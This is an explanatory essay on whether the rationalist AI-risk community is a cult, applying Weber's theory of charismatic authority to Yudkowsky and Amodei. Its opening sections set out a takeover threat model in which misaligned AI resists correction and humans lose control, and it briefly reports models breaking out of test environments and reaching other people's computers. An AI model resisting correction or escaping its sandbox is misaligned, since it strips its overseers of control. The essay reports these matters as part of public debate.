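# Is the rationalist AI-risk community a cult? Charismatic authority, millenarianism and the limits of religious readings

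## Who calls the AI-risk community a cult, and what do they mean?

The rationalist community is a movement of bloggers, programmers and researchers that formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). Its name has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Members try to improve their own reasoning using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many of them believe that AI more capable than humans could kill everyone. Critics have called the community a cult or a doomsday religion for years. In September 2026 the same words appeared on cable news and widely on social media, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction.

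### The community and its argument

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, never attended high school or university and taught himself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of future AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred blog posts on science, philosophy and errors of human judgement, which readers call the Sequences. LessWrong, the forum he opened in February 2009, is still the community's main home online. Many members arrived through his 660,000-word novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero approaches magic as a scientist would. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said the novel had led them to the site.

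The movement has group houses in several cities and a headquarters of sorts in Berkeley called Lighthaven, which the reporter Cade Metz described in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). Lighthaven is a former hotel with five buildings and a small park, and the organisation that runs LessWrong bought it through a subsidiary for $16.5 million. People meet there every Tuesday to discuss the Sequences. In summer it houses a training programme for newcomers to AI safety research, which one participant told Metz was a more important way into the field than academia.

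Effective altruism is a movement that shares members, funders and ideas with the rationalists. Its followers try to calculate which use of money or working time does the most good. Some choose global health or animal welfare, others protecting humanity from AI. According to The New York Times, the two movements have together put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks, much of it from Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The overlap confuses the dispute over cults. Several prominent critics target effective altruism and leave Yudkowsky out, so people often use facts about one movement as evidence against the other.

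The AI-risk argument, which many researchers outside the community also accept, starts from the fact that several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their goals, and nobody yet can reliably ensure that a system ends up with the goals its makers intended. Supporters argue that a system with other goals, and more ability than its supervisors, would probably seek resources and resist correction, because both are useful for almost any goal. Humans could then lose control permanently and die out. The argument concerns future systems, not today's chatbots, and its supporters put the odds anywhere from a little over ten per cent to near certainty.

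### Three charges in one word

In everyday speech, a cult is a group, usually small, whose members submit to a leader who manipulates or harms them. Most scholars of religion avoid the word in their own writing. It has implied danger and fraud since the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, and newspapers have applied it to so many different groups that it no longer describes any particular way of organising people. Scholars instead use "new religious movement" for a religious group of recent origin, so that they can study it without condemning it first. "Millenarian" describes people who expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, usually through catastrophe.

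Critics who call the rationalists a cult may mean any of three things. They may mean that members defer to Yudkowsky, or to an inner circle, when they ought to think for themselves. They may mean that the community's beliefs and customs resemble a religion's, with a scripture, a holy day, an apocalypse and some hope of salvation. Or they may mean that the warnings about AI are groundless because they come from a cult.

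Testing the charge of obedience means finding out who makes decisions and what happens to members who disagree, while testing the charge of religious form means comparing texts and rituals. Neither test involves examining AI systems, so neither can show that the warnings are false. A congregation that sang hymns about a coming asteroid impact would be religious in form even if the asteroid were real.

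A critic can also reject the AI-risk argument without calling the community a cult. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence in the title, then criticizes the "ideological commitments" of the laboratories trying to build it. He has to support his disbelief with what he can show about the technology. His complaint about ideology is separate and would still stand even if he were wrong about superintelligence.

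### Journalists and essayists

Metz's article of 4 August 2025 is the best-known statement of the charge that the community has the form of a religion. He called Lighthaven a "temple", compared the Tuesday reading group to Bible study and wrote of the community's "near-religious concerns" about AI. He also quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, who asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be" to count as a cult and answered "Not much". Epstein cited the billions of dollars at stake and the reach of the group's "eccentric vision". These are facts about the group's power, and many companies also have billions of dollars and an eccentric vision, yet few people would call them cults for that reason. The article doesn't take a side on whether the community's warnings are true.

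Eight days later Metz defended his wording to a LessWrong writer who had criticised the community in print. The writer published the exchange as *My interview with Cade Metz on his reporting*. He objected to "near-religious", and more strongly to the audio commentary on the article, which had described "an argument based on faith". Metz replied that nobody knows how to get from present systems to one that could destroy humanity, and that readers needed to understand this "leap of faith". The interviewer answered that an uncertain argument about probabilities is not a leap of faith. He cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which had found that the length of task the models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz pointed out that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

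By that stage of the conversation, the two were weighing evidence about AI and had stopped using religious vocabulary because they didn't need it. Metz had fair points about the missing step in the argument and about disagreement among experts, and he could have made both without the word "faith". A gap weakens an argument, but further evidence can still fill the gap or widen it.

In response to Metz's article, The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* changed "techno-religion" to "cult" in its headline. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) criticized Metz as too kind because he had profiled an "arguably cult-y" community but left out "the probably actual cult that spun out" of it, a violent offshoot whose members police had arrested earlier that year. SFist distinguished the parent movement from the offshoot, which many later critics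 did not. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman in October 2025, Watkins (2025) presented Yudkowsky as a guru and traced his fears to an obsession with death and dread of a "techno-deity".

The longest recent treatment of this kind is the essayist Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), whose section headings include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan describes the Secular Solstice of December 2025, when nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for songs and readings as the chandeliers were slowly dimmed. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, who has described his role as that of a "village priest", told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The scene is strong evidence of religious form but poor evidence of obedience to Yudkowsky. Arnold founded the festival himself and had by then largely handed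 it over to other organisers, and Duncan mentions no part that Yudkowsky played in founding it.

Duncan holds that to judge how grave the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it." Judging by the summary that heads the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), he stops short of calling the warnings false and allows that they may well be sincere. His concern is that the people who assess AI systems and the people whose systems they assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. He therefore asks for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside oversight. A reader who fully accepts the AI-risk argument could want all of these measures, and perhaps should want them more than a sceptic does.

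The word has separately been applied to effective altruism. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in The New Atlantis, lists a castle in the Czech Republic, a £15 million manor house near Oxford, reports of sexual harassment in a group house and the popularity of polyamory, and says it is hard not to think "cult". Luxury and misconduct deserve criticism in their own right, but they don't show that members obey anyone.

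### Scholars

Academic critics mostly limit themselves to similarities in form between these beliefs and religion, and they usually criticize a wider group than the rationalists. Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* argues that the beliefs and rituals of the whole technology industry resemble religion. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, begins with the promises of earlier futurists, who expected technology to lengthen life and free the mind from the body. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, once a transhumanist and now by their own description an "ardent apostate", told Religion News Service for *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* that rationalism belongs to a cluster of futurist ideologies that together form a "secular religion". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call that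 cluster TESCREAL.

Torres has perhaps argued harder than anyone that the rationalist movement has the form of a religion, but does not conclude that AI is safe. In the same interview, Torres said that an attempt to realise the futurists' vision would end in human extinction. Torres also counts the rationalists' enemies, the "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible, as members of the same faith. If Torres is right, we cannot use religious form to decide which camp to believe.

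### Political and business opponents

The charge of falsehood comes mainly from people who want AI to be developed quickly. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. In April 2026, on the day a man threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's gate, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for the violence of "their followers", and attached a photograph of Charles Manson, according to Religion News Service. This is the most extreme version of the charge of obedience. Manson directed people who lived with him, whereas the suspect in the attack had a much looser tie to Yudkowsky, whose influence he had cited in a podcast interview. Yudkowsky condemned the attack.

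Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has repeated the cult charge more often than any other executive. La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA* reports an autumn 2025 interview in which he said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling the absence of God with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans in all areas. In the same interview, he called pessimism a fundraising strategy, because a company that claims its product will put everyone out of work is also telling investors how powerful the product is.

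On 16 September 2026 he told Fox News that effective altruism, which he called the dominant culture of the AI laboratories, was "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality" and went back to the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing", remarks that Townhall (2026) quoted with approval. The News International's *Will AI beat cancer?* quotes him on CBS in October calling the researchers' warnings a "theological critique", which the public could "weigh" against "the empirical facts of what is actually happening".

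Sankar's advice to weigh the warnings against empirical facts is sound, but he classes them as theology before weighing them. The fact that people made these predictions before present systems existed does little to support his case, because it leaves open whether the systems have since behaved as predicted. His two explanations of the warnings also conflict, since an executive who spreads alarm to raise money need not believe it, while a researcher in a doomsday cult does. Both kinds of people may exist, but then a critic has to say which kind a given speaker is.

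President Trump dismisses warnings about AI risk as false but hardly describes them in religious terms. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) collects posts in which he called the warnings a "hoax", likened them to warnings about climate change and hinted that the people behind them were working against American interests.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

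On 8 September 2026, eight days before Sankar's Fox interview, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which made the quarrel front-page news. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage of development that gives a large AI model its general abilities. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his thread, in which he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

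Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, answered within hours. (Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.) He said that Coxon, his former colleague, was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Coxon and Hubinger both added that current models pose no threat of extinction, but many of the angrier replies ignored this.

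The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The timing was bad for the industry because both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or gained access to other people's computers. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed, although Musk had just called Coxon's resignation a "psy-op". The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a rationalist's account of the aftermath.

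The cult charge spread fast partly because Coxon was hard to dismiss in the usual ways. He had built the systems himself, so nobody could call him ignorant of them. He had also left Anthropic after four months, when staff had to stay six months for any shares to vest, so the accusation that he was talking up his own stock did not fit. Critics could still attack his background. On 9 September an X user, Nathan Halberstadt, wrote that Coxon came from "one of the most extreme parts of the EA cult", EA being effective altruism. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reprinted the post and listed the connections: a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, one of Moskovitz's foundations, and reposts within fifteen minutes by three well-known advocates of AI regulation. The label was also already in use. The New York Post had called effective altruism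 "cult-like" in May, in *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), and in September it ran another story linking the movement to Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown.

Some of the connections are real. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon spent part of his twenties among London rationalists, and that he says he relates to the movement but opposes some of its customs, including polyamory and veganism. By his account, he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his statement. But he had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "coming out". The two accounts are compatible only if taking advice does not count as working with someone.

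Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes much further. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, grants that Coxon's fear is "heartfelt" but presents him as a member of "an organized ideological group" who entered the industry as a believer and then chose when to act. The Hindustan Times profile fits that story badly. A former OpenAI colleague remembered Coxon as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining work by arguing that it was dangerous. The record supports the existence of an informal network that helped a sympathetic newcomer get attention, much as networks around any political cause do. Even the plainly hostile Townhall conceded that none of its findings "necessarily disproves Coxon's claims".

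### What the critics stand to gain

Many of the people who call the community a cult have a stake in the debate. Palantir sells AI software to the American military, intelligence agencies and businesses, according to International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking*. Rules that slowed AI down could cost it money. Andreessen's firm has AI investments to protect, and the Trump administration regards AI as a source of national power. Torres has no such financial interest, but someone who publicly leaves a movement stakes their reputation on it being as bad as they said.

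The AI-risk side has interests too. Moskovitz funds advocacy of strict AI regulation and, according to Townhall, also holds a stake in Anthropic, which might cope with such regulation better than smaller rivals would. Sankar's remark about fundraising is part of the same criticism. Mowshowitz replies that the laboratories discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. He is also a partisan, and his evidence is stronger for some companies than for others.

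Palantir may profit if people believe Sankar, which is a reason to check what he says about the laboratories, but he may be right. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be mistaken about what AI will do.

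## Does Yudkowsky hold charismatic authority in Weber's sense?

Critics who call Yudkowsky a guru or a prophet are borrowing an idea from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Weber asked why people obey, and one of his answers was that they sometimes believe their leader has an extraordinary gift. He called rule on that basis charismatic authority. He also described how such a leader finds helpers, funds his mission, treats doubters and loses his authority. We can compare that description with what Yudkowsky and the rationalists have done.

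### Authority and influence

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of part of his *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) distinguished authority from power. Anyone who can get their way against resistance, by whatever means, has power. Authority exists only where a particular group of people will probably obey a command. To obey is to act on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its merits. A soldier who marches on his officer's order despite thinking the plan stupid is obeying the officer, but he isn't obeying a friend who persuades him to march.

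Weber deliberately left influence out of his definition of authority. Some people sway others because they are attractive, good at sport or skilled in discussion, but he did not count these advantages as authority. A big bank that can force smaller rivals into a cartel does not have authority over them for that reason alone. It would have authority if its managers could give the others orders, expect them to comply whatever the orders contained, and check that they did. Weber admitted that the boundary is blurred in practice, and he thought a salon could come very close to a system of domination without being one.

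LessWrong resembles a salon more than a church or an army. Suppose a programmer reads Yudkowsky, finds the AI-risk argument convincing and leaves her job to work on AI safety. If she would have ignored him had he simply told her to resign, he has influenced her but has no authority over her in Weber's sense. Critics who count the careers he has changed are measuring influence. Outsiders can't easily distinguish it from authority, because people who defer to somebody often believe he has persuaded them. The best evidence comes from cases where Yudkowsky wanted his readers to do one thing and they had their own reasons to do another.

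### Three grounds for obedience

Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept orders as legitimate. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only because the rules give him his post. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, writes in his introduction that an official has powers within a defined area and is a private individual outside it. The official draws a fixed salary, answers to the rank above him and typically owes his post to technical training. Under traditional authority, people are loyal to whoever occupies a position that custom has made sacred, and a ruler who wants to change something has to pretend that the new way is old. Under charismatic authority, they obey one person because they trust in his holiness, heroism or exemplary character.

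Traditional and rational-legal authority belong to settled, routine life, Parsons explains, whereas a charismatic leader always opposes some established part of his society and imposes new duties on his followers. Weber took his formula for this from the Gospels: "It is written … but I say unto you". He also warned that real cases are rarely pure, so a single charismatic feature doesn't make an organisation charismatic, and an organisation with paid staff can still be charismatic.

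### A gift in the eyes of the followers

The word charisma comes from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. Weber used it for a quality that leads people to set someone apart from ordinary humans and treat him as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The definition doesn't require him to actually have them. Weber's examples include Norse berserkers, shamans and Kurt Eisner, the journalist who led the Bavarian revolution of 1918. He also lists Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he said may have been a sophisticated swindler. Weber wrote that sociology has to put all of them on the same level as the men conventionally called the greatest heroes, prophets and saviours.

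Critics often overlook this neutrality. A sociologist who showed that Yudkowsky was a charismatic leader would learn what his followers believe about him and how they behave, but not whether AI is dangerous. The finding wouldn't be an insult either, because Weber's category can include leaders who were right.

Later readers of Weber have moved the emphasis further away from the leader's personality. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority is a social status that comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, finds passages where Weber also locates charisma in institutions, roles and rituals of investiture. If *Charisma disenchanted* is right, it matters little whether Yudkowsky is impressive in person. Barisione's reading allows that people could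 revere an organisation whose head they hardly think about.

In Weber's account, followers have a duty to recognize the charismatic leader. They usually want some sign of his gift, originally a miracle, but he doesn't regard his claim as depending on their approval, and he treats those who resist him as failing in their duty. Two rivals who both claim charisma cannot both be right, so they have to settle it by a contest. The leader must also keep proving himself. If he goes too long without success, and above all if his followers gain nothing from his leadership, they will probably stop believing in him. Weber gives the example of the emperors of China, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods and might even have to abdicate.

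The leader's helpers are disciples, whom he calls because he sees a gift in them too. They have no fixed duties, salaries or prospects of promotion. They live on plunder or on donations, which can be very large and can come through foundations. According to Weber, charismatic movements despise earning a regular income from steady business, though he conceded that this was often more an ideal than a fact.

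Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* explains that charismatic authority rests on a personal relationship and therefore can't directly survive the loss of the leader. A group that wants to continue needs an orderly way to decide who leads next. It may search for a person with the right qualities, consult an oracle, or accept a successor named by the leader or his staff. It may also treat charisma as inherited or as belonging to an office. Weber called this change routinisation, and it usually produces a tradition or a bureaucracy.

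### Six expectations

If Yudkowsky held charismatic authority over the rationalist community, Weber's account would lead one to expect the following.

| Expectation | What Yudkowsky and the community have done | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Followers believe that he personally has an exceptional gift | Many revere his essays, and he has described his own insight as unmatched | Partial |
| They carry out his commands because he gave them | He rarely gives any, and people he influenced founded companies that he wants closed | Poor |
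| His helpers are disciples without posts, pay or careers | His institute has salaried staff and a chief executive, and other people run the community's main institutions | Poor |
| Gifts pay for the mission | Wealthy donors have supported his institute since 2000 | Good, but most charities would pass |
| Followers treat open disagreement as a breach of duty | A long rebuttal of him is among the most popular posts on LessWrong | Poor |
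| He loses his following if he keeps failing | He announced in 2022 that his project had failed, and his audience grew | Unclear |

The first two rows matter most because Weber defines charismatic authority by belief in the leader's gift and the obedience that follows from it.

### Reverence and self-image

Some readers certainly hold this belief. New members still work through the Sequences together more than fifteen years after Yudkowsky finished them. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan says the essays implicitly promise that an art of better thinking exists, that its students can become brilliant and happy, and that they can then join a small elite who will shape the future of humanity. Brennan calls this promise untrue. Several people told Brennan that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. Brennan thinks many of the people drawn to the essays would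 like to join one, and want a trustworthy authority to change how they think and then give them a part in the plan to save the world.

Brennan is a rationalist and knows many of the people in the article personally, which may make the portrait of the community too kind overall. But this observation is unflattering, and it agrees with Weber, who traced the recognition of a charismatic leader to enthusiasm or to "despair and hope". There is a demand for a prophet among newcomers, but that doesn't show whether Yudkowsky meets it.

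Yudkowsky's writing sometimes reads as if he holds charismatic authority. In June 2022 he posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, a numbered list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end he wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it could not make anyone a core alignment researcher. Only someone who could have written it from scratch, without prompting, would be his peer, he wrote, and apparently nobody had done so in the years when he was busy with other things. He allowed that someone might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful.

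Few scientists talk about themselves this way, and a critic can fairly call it grandiose. It fits Weber's picture of the prophet, who doesn't think his gift depends on what the public thinks of him. Yudkowsky's standard for colleagues also resembles the way a charismatic leader picks disciples, by looking for a gift like his own. But in other respects, this is a strange passage for a cult leader to write. He told readers that agreeing with him was worth very little, and he complained that he had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse. A leader who wanted obedience would have less reason to disparage people who merely accept what he says.

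Weber's definition depends on how others see Yudkowsky, and the list is evidence only of how he sees himself. Two weeks later Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published a point-by-point answer on the same forum. He agreed that humanity could well lose control to AI systems permanently. He disagreed that researchers could learn little from experiments on weaker systems, and he expected AI to help with alignment research before it became dangerous enough to take over. He also rejected the claim about peers. He thought the list mostly collected existing points to teach or persuade, and that other researchers had not written one because they had better things to do.

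LessWrong's readers gave both posts some of the highest scores in the forum's history, and many of the same people probably voted for both, as one would expect if they were judging the arguments. Under charismatic authority, a rival who denies the leader's special insight commits an offence, and one side has to lose. Voting takes little effort, though, and a popular rebuttal from an eminent researcher doesn't prove that an unknown newcomer could contradict Yudkowsky as comfortably.

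The Singularity Institute's funding is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's charismatic authority than it seems, because new charities and young scientists also often start with a patron who likes them. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made their money in technology, funded the institute at its founding, when Yudkowsky was twenty. The investor Peter Thiel later became a major donor. They were backing a person, because there was hardly any research to judge. This does fit Weber's account of prophets, almost all of whom, he says, have lived on voluntary gifts.

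Weber's requirement that a charismatic leader keep succeeding is harder to apply. Yudkowsky set out to make advanced AI safe, and by 2022 he was telling readers that the attempt had failed and that he saw almost no hope. A war leader who said this would soon lose his followers. Yudkowsky instead reached more people than ever, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025. Perhaps readers wanted his arguments and had never expected him to succeed. But they might also see him as a prophet of disaster and take each advance in AI as a sign that he was right, in which case bad news would strengthen his position. The sales figures are compatible with both explanations.

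### What happens when he gives advice

Obedience is easier to observe, and there is little of it. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has consistently stayed out of efforts to organise the community, from its first group house to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. Brennan also says he rarely directs his fans to do anything, except to read his erotic fan fiction. His followers might still obey him if he gave orders, but Weber defined authority by the probability that orders will be obeyed, and Yudkowsky gives so few that there is little evidence for estimating it.

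Yudkowsky's clearest order was a ban on discussing one thought experiment on LessWrong, and it held for years. He had founded the forum and could delete posts, so the ban shows the ordinary power of a website's owner, and we can't infer from it whether anyone thought he had an exceptional gift, as Weber's charismatic authority requires.

People influenced by Yudkowsky have repeatedly gone against his most important advice, which concerns building advanced AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed crediting him, because Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a catastrophe. But even if Altman exaggerated by half, Yudkowsky would still have had a large effect on the industry, opposite to the one he wanted. In March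 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, but the laboratories continued them.

Anthropic is an even better test, because so many of its staff share friends and beliefs with the rationalists. People who take jobs there have usually heard Yudkowsky's case against building such systems and decided that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave it to others. Yudkowsky thinks that decision could help to kill everyone. If he held charismatic authority over the community, its members would treat these people as apostates, yet the two groups still mix, as Duncan's description of one small circle of acquaintances shows.

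Some rationalists do defer, though often to someone other than Yudkowsky, so the community can have a problem with charismatic leaders even if he isn't one. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, said that members "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Weber's type fits Brent Dill, who led a small group on the fringe of the community, much better than it fits Yudkowsky. Brennan reports that some people devoted themselves to curing Dill's depression because he had convinced them he was an extraordinary genius.

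### Institutes, grants and company policy

A defender of the charismatic reading can reply that all this evidence comes from too late a period. Yudkowsky may have had real authority over a handful of people around 2005, and outsiders may now be seeing the result of routinisation. The early Singularity Institute did look something like Weber's circle of disciples, in that an unusually confident young man and a tiny staff pursued an enormous mission and lived on gifts.

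MIRI, as the institute is now called, has since acquired the marks of legal authority, such as job titles, salaries and a board. A series of other people have directed it, and when it reorganised in 2023, Malo Bourgon became chief executive while Yudkowsky chaired the board. Donors also became more formal. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Moskovitz funded, asked outside researchers to review MIRI's papers before making its first large grant to the institute in 2016. It recorded strong reservations about the work but still gave half a million dollars. The money was a gift, but Open Philanthropy had first asked for an assessment of technical competence, as a bureaucracy would.

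Yudkowsky's attempt to replace himself resembles the search for a successor that Weber describes, and by his own account it failed. In Weber's theory, this should have caused a crisis, because a charismatic group without an heir doesn't know whom to obey. No such crisis occurred. LessWrong and the yearly festivals don't need Yudkowsky's permission to continue. If he retired, the community would lose its best-known writer, but it has no leadership position for anyone to inherit.

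The companies have set up departments and written documents to address worries that Yudkowsky helped to spread. Anthropic has a head of alignment science, and it trains its model Claude to follow a 23,000-word constitution. One could call this routinisation only loosely, because routinised charisma passes on a right to command, as when a bishop inherits authority from the apostles. Nobody at Anthropic claims to hold a post as Yudkowsky's successor or has to ask what he thinks. His ideas reached the companies in the usual way, through people who had read about them and then changed them.

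### Dario Amodei as a rival candidate

In 2026 several journalists applied the same vocabulary to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with its stock market flotation. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, described its workforce as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer, and reported that some researchers called it "cultish". She also detected religious overtones in Amodei's monthly talks with employees about the future of AI, which staff call "Dario Vision Quests".

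Unlike Yudkowsky, Amodei has a large number of people who carry out his decisions. Weber counted an employer's authority over workers as real authority, even though it begins with a freely signed contract. But most of it is legal authority, since employees follow the chief executive of any company because of his position and would follow his replacement. Evidence of charisma would have to include obedience that the position doesn't explain.

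Anthropic's founding is the best candidate for charismatic authority in Weber's sense. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to create Anthropic when he had no company to offer them, and in the early days he played the part of a "wise professor". He thought aloud on the company's internal message system and trusted employees to keep what he said confidential. This is fairly close to Weber's leader with a circle of people he has called, although friends who leave a firm together to start a competitor often look similar.

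Amodei still puts a great deal of effort into conviction. He has said that he spends up to 40 per cent of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). He also seems willing to set custom aside on his own judgement. According to The Information, a director suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, like those other technology giants had run in their boom years. Amodei refused, saying that people had done this in the past and that the stakes were now "more existential". The company later broadcast a television advertisement that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. The Information also reports that he has largely ignored business precedent and the advice of anyone outside a tight inner circle. This contempt for precedent fits Weber's account of charismatic authority, but many successful founders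 share it.

In November 2026 Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's staff genuinely think they "know what's best for the world", as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. A former employee told her that many of them believe they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity, and so think it responsible for the firm to gain more power. She also reported that Amodei often describes to staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. If the account is accurate, it ought to worry people outside the company. But the former employee described trust in the firm and its mission, which is closer to Barisione's charisma of institutions than to devotion to one man.

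Axios reported on 25 November that many people at Anthropic expect humanity to hand some decisions to superintelligent AI one day, and that a company slide from several years earlier had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied publicly the same day. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints Axios's account of the reply, he wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing government by AI with the automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. People familiar with discussions inside the company nevertheless told Axios that many there did expect AI to be given some of humanity's decisions.

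That quarrel is about who should govern in future, and Amodei's answer doesn't show how his employees regard him. Whoever wrote the slide imagined a machine, rather than the chief executive, as the superhuman ruler.

Anthropic's ordinary business as a very large company counts against the charismatic reading. According to The Week, it had about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, and the sale of shares made nearly all of them millionaires. In Weber's account of charisma, warriors may take plunder, but share options that vest on a schedule are closer to the regular income that disciples despise. Amodei reportedly worries that recent recruits haven't come for the mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). Staff also contradict the company in public, as Hubinger did when he backed Coxon's warning.

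Albergotti's article suggests that the professor's frank talk suited a small group of researchers but became risky once the company had grown so large that outsiders weighed every word. Amodei probably had some charismatic authority over the people who founded Anthropic with him, and he now relies mostly on the authority of his post. Observers could distinguish the two if he lost the post or asked employees for something their contracts don't require, such as giving up their shares to slow the company down.

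## Does concern about AI risk depend on one founder?

Yudkowsky's admirers and his harshest critics both put him at the beginning of concern about AI risk. *The end is nigh*, an admiring piece in The Spectator, describes him as one of the first people to take superintelligence seriously, and credits him with helping DeepMind's founders meet their first funder and with inspiring the founders of effective altruism. In a hostile essay for The Economist, *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes two warring cults in Silicon Valley, one that worships progress and one that is terrified of godlike machines. He writes that Yudkowsky "fathered" the rationalist movement, and that rationalism explains why the pioneers of AI became obsessed with existential risk.

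In 2025 Cade Metz was planning a book along similar lines. Zack M. Davis, the LessWrong writer who had disputed Metz's phrase "near-religious", summarised the book's subject as an obscure internet ideology that had driven the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In these stories, concern about AI risk comes from one man, Yudkowsky. That assumption lets admirers count every worried scientist as a late convert to his view and critics dismiss the same scientists as his followers.

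The premise could mean that Yudkowsky had the idea first, that he created the organisations that work on AI risk, or that people who worry about AI today do so because of him. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Warnings before Yudkowsky

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than computers. A 2026 essay in *Prospect* traces them from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned Butler in his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" and said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip humans, and people should expect them to take control at some stage.

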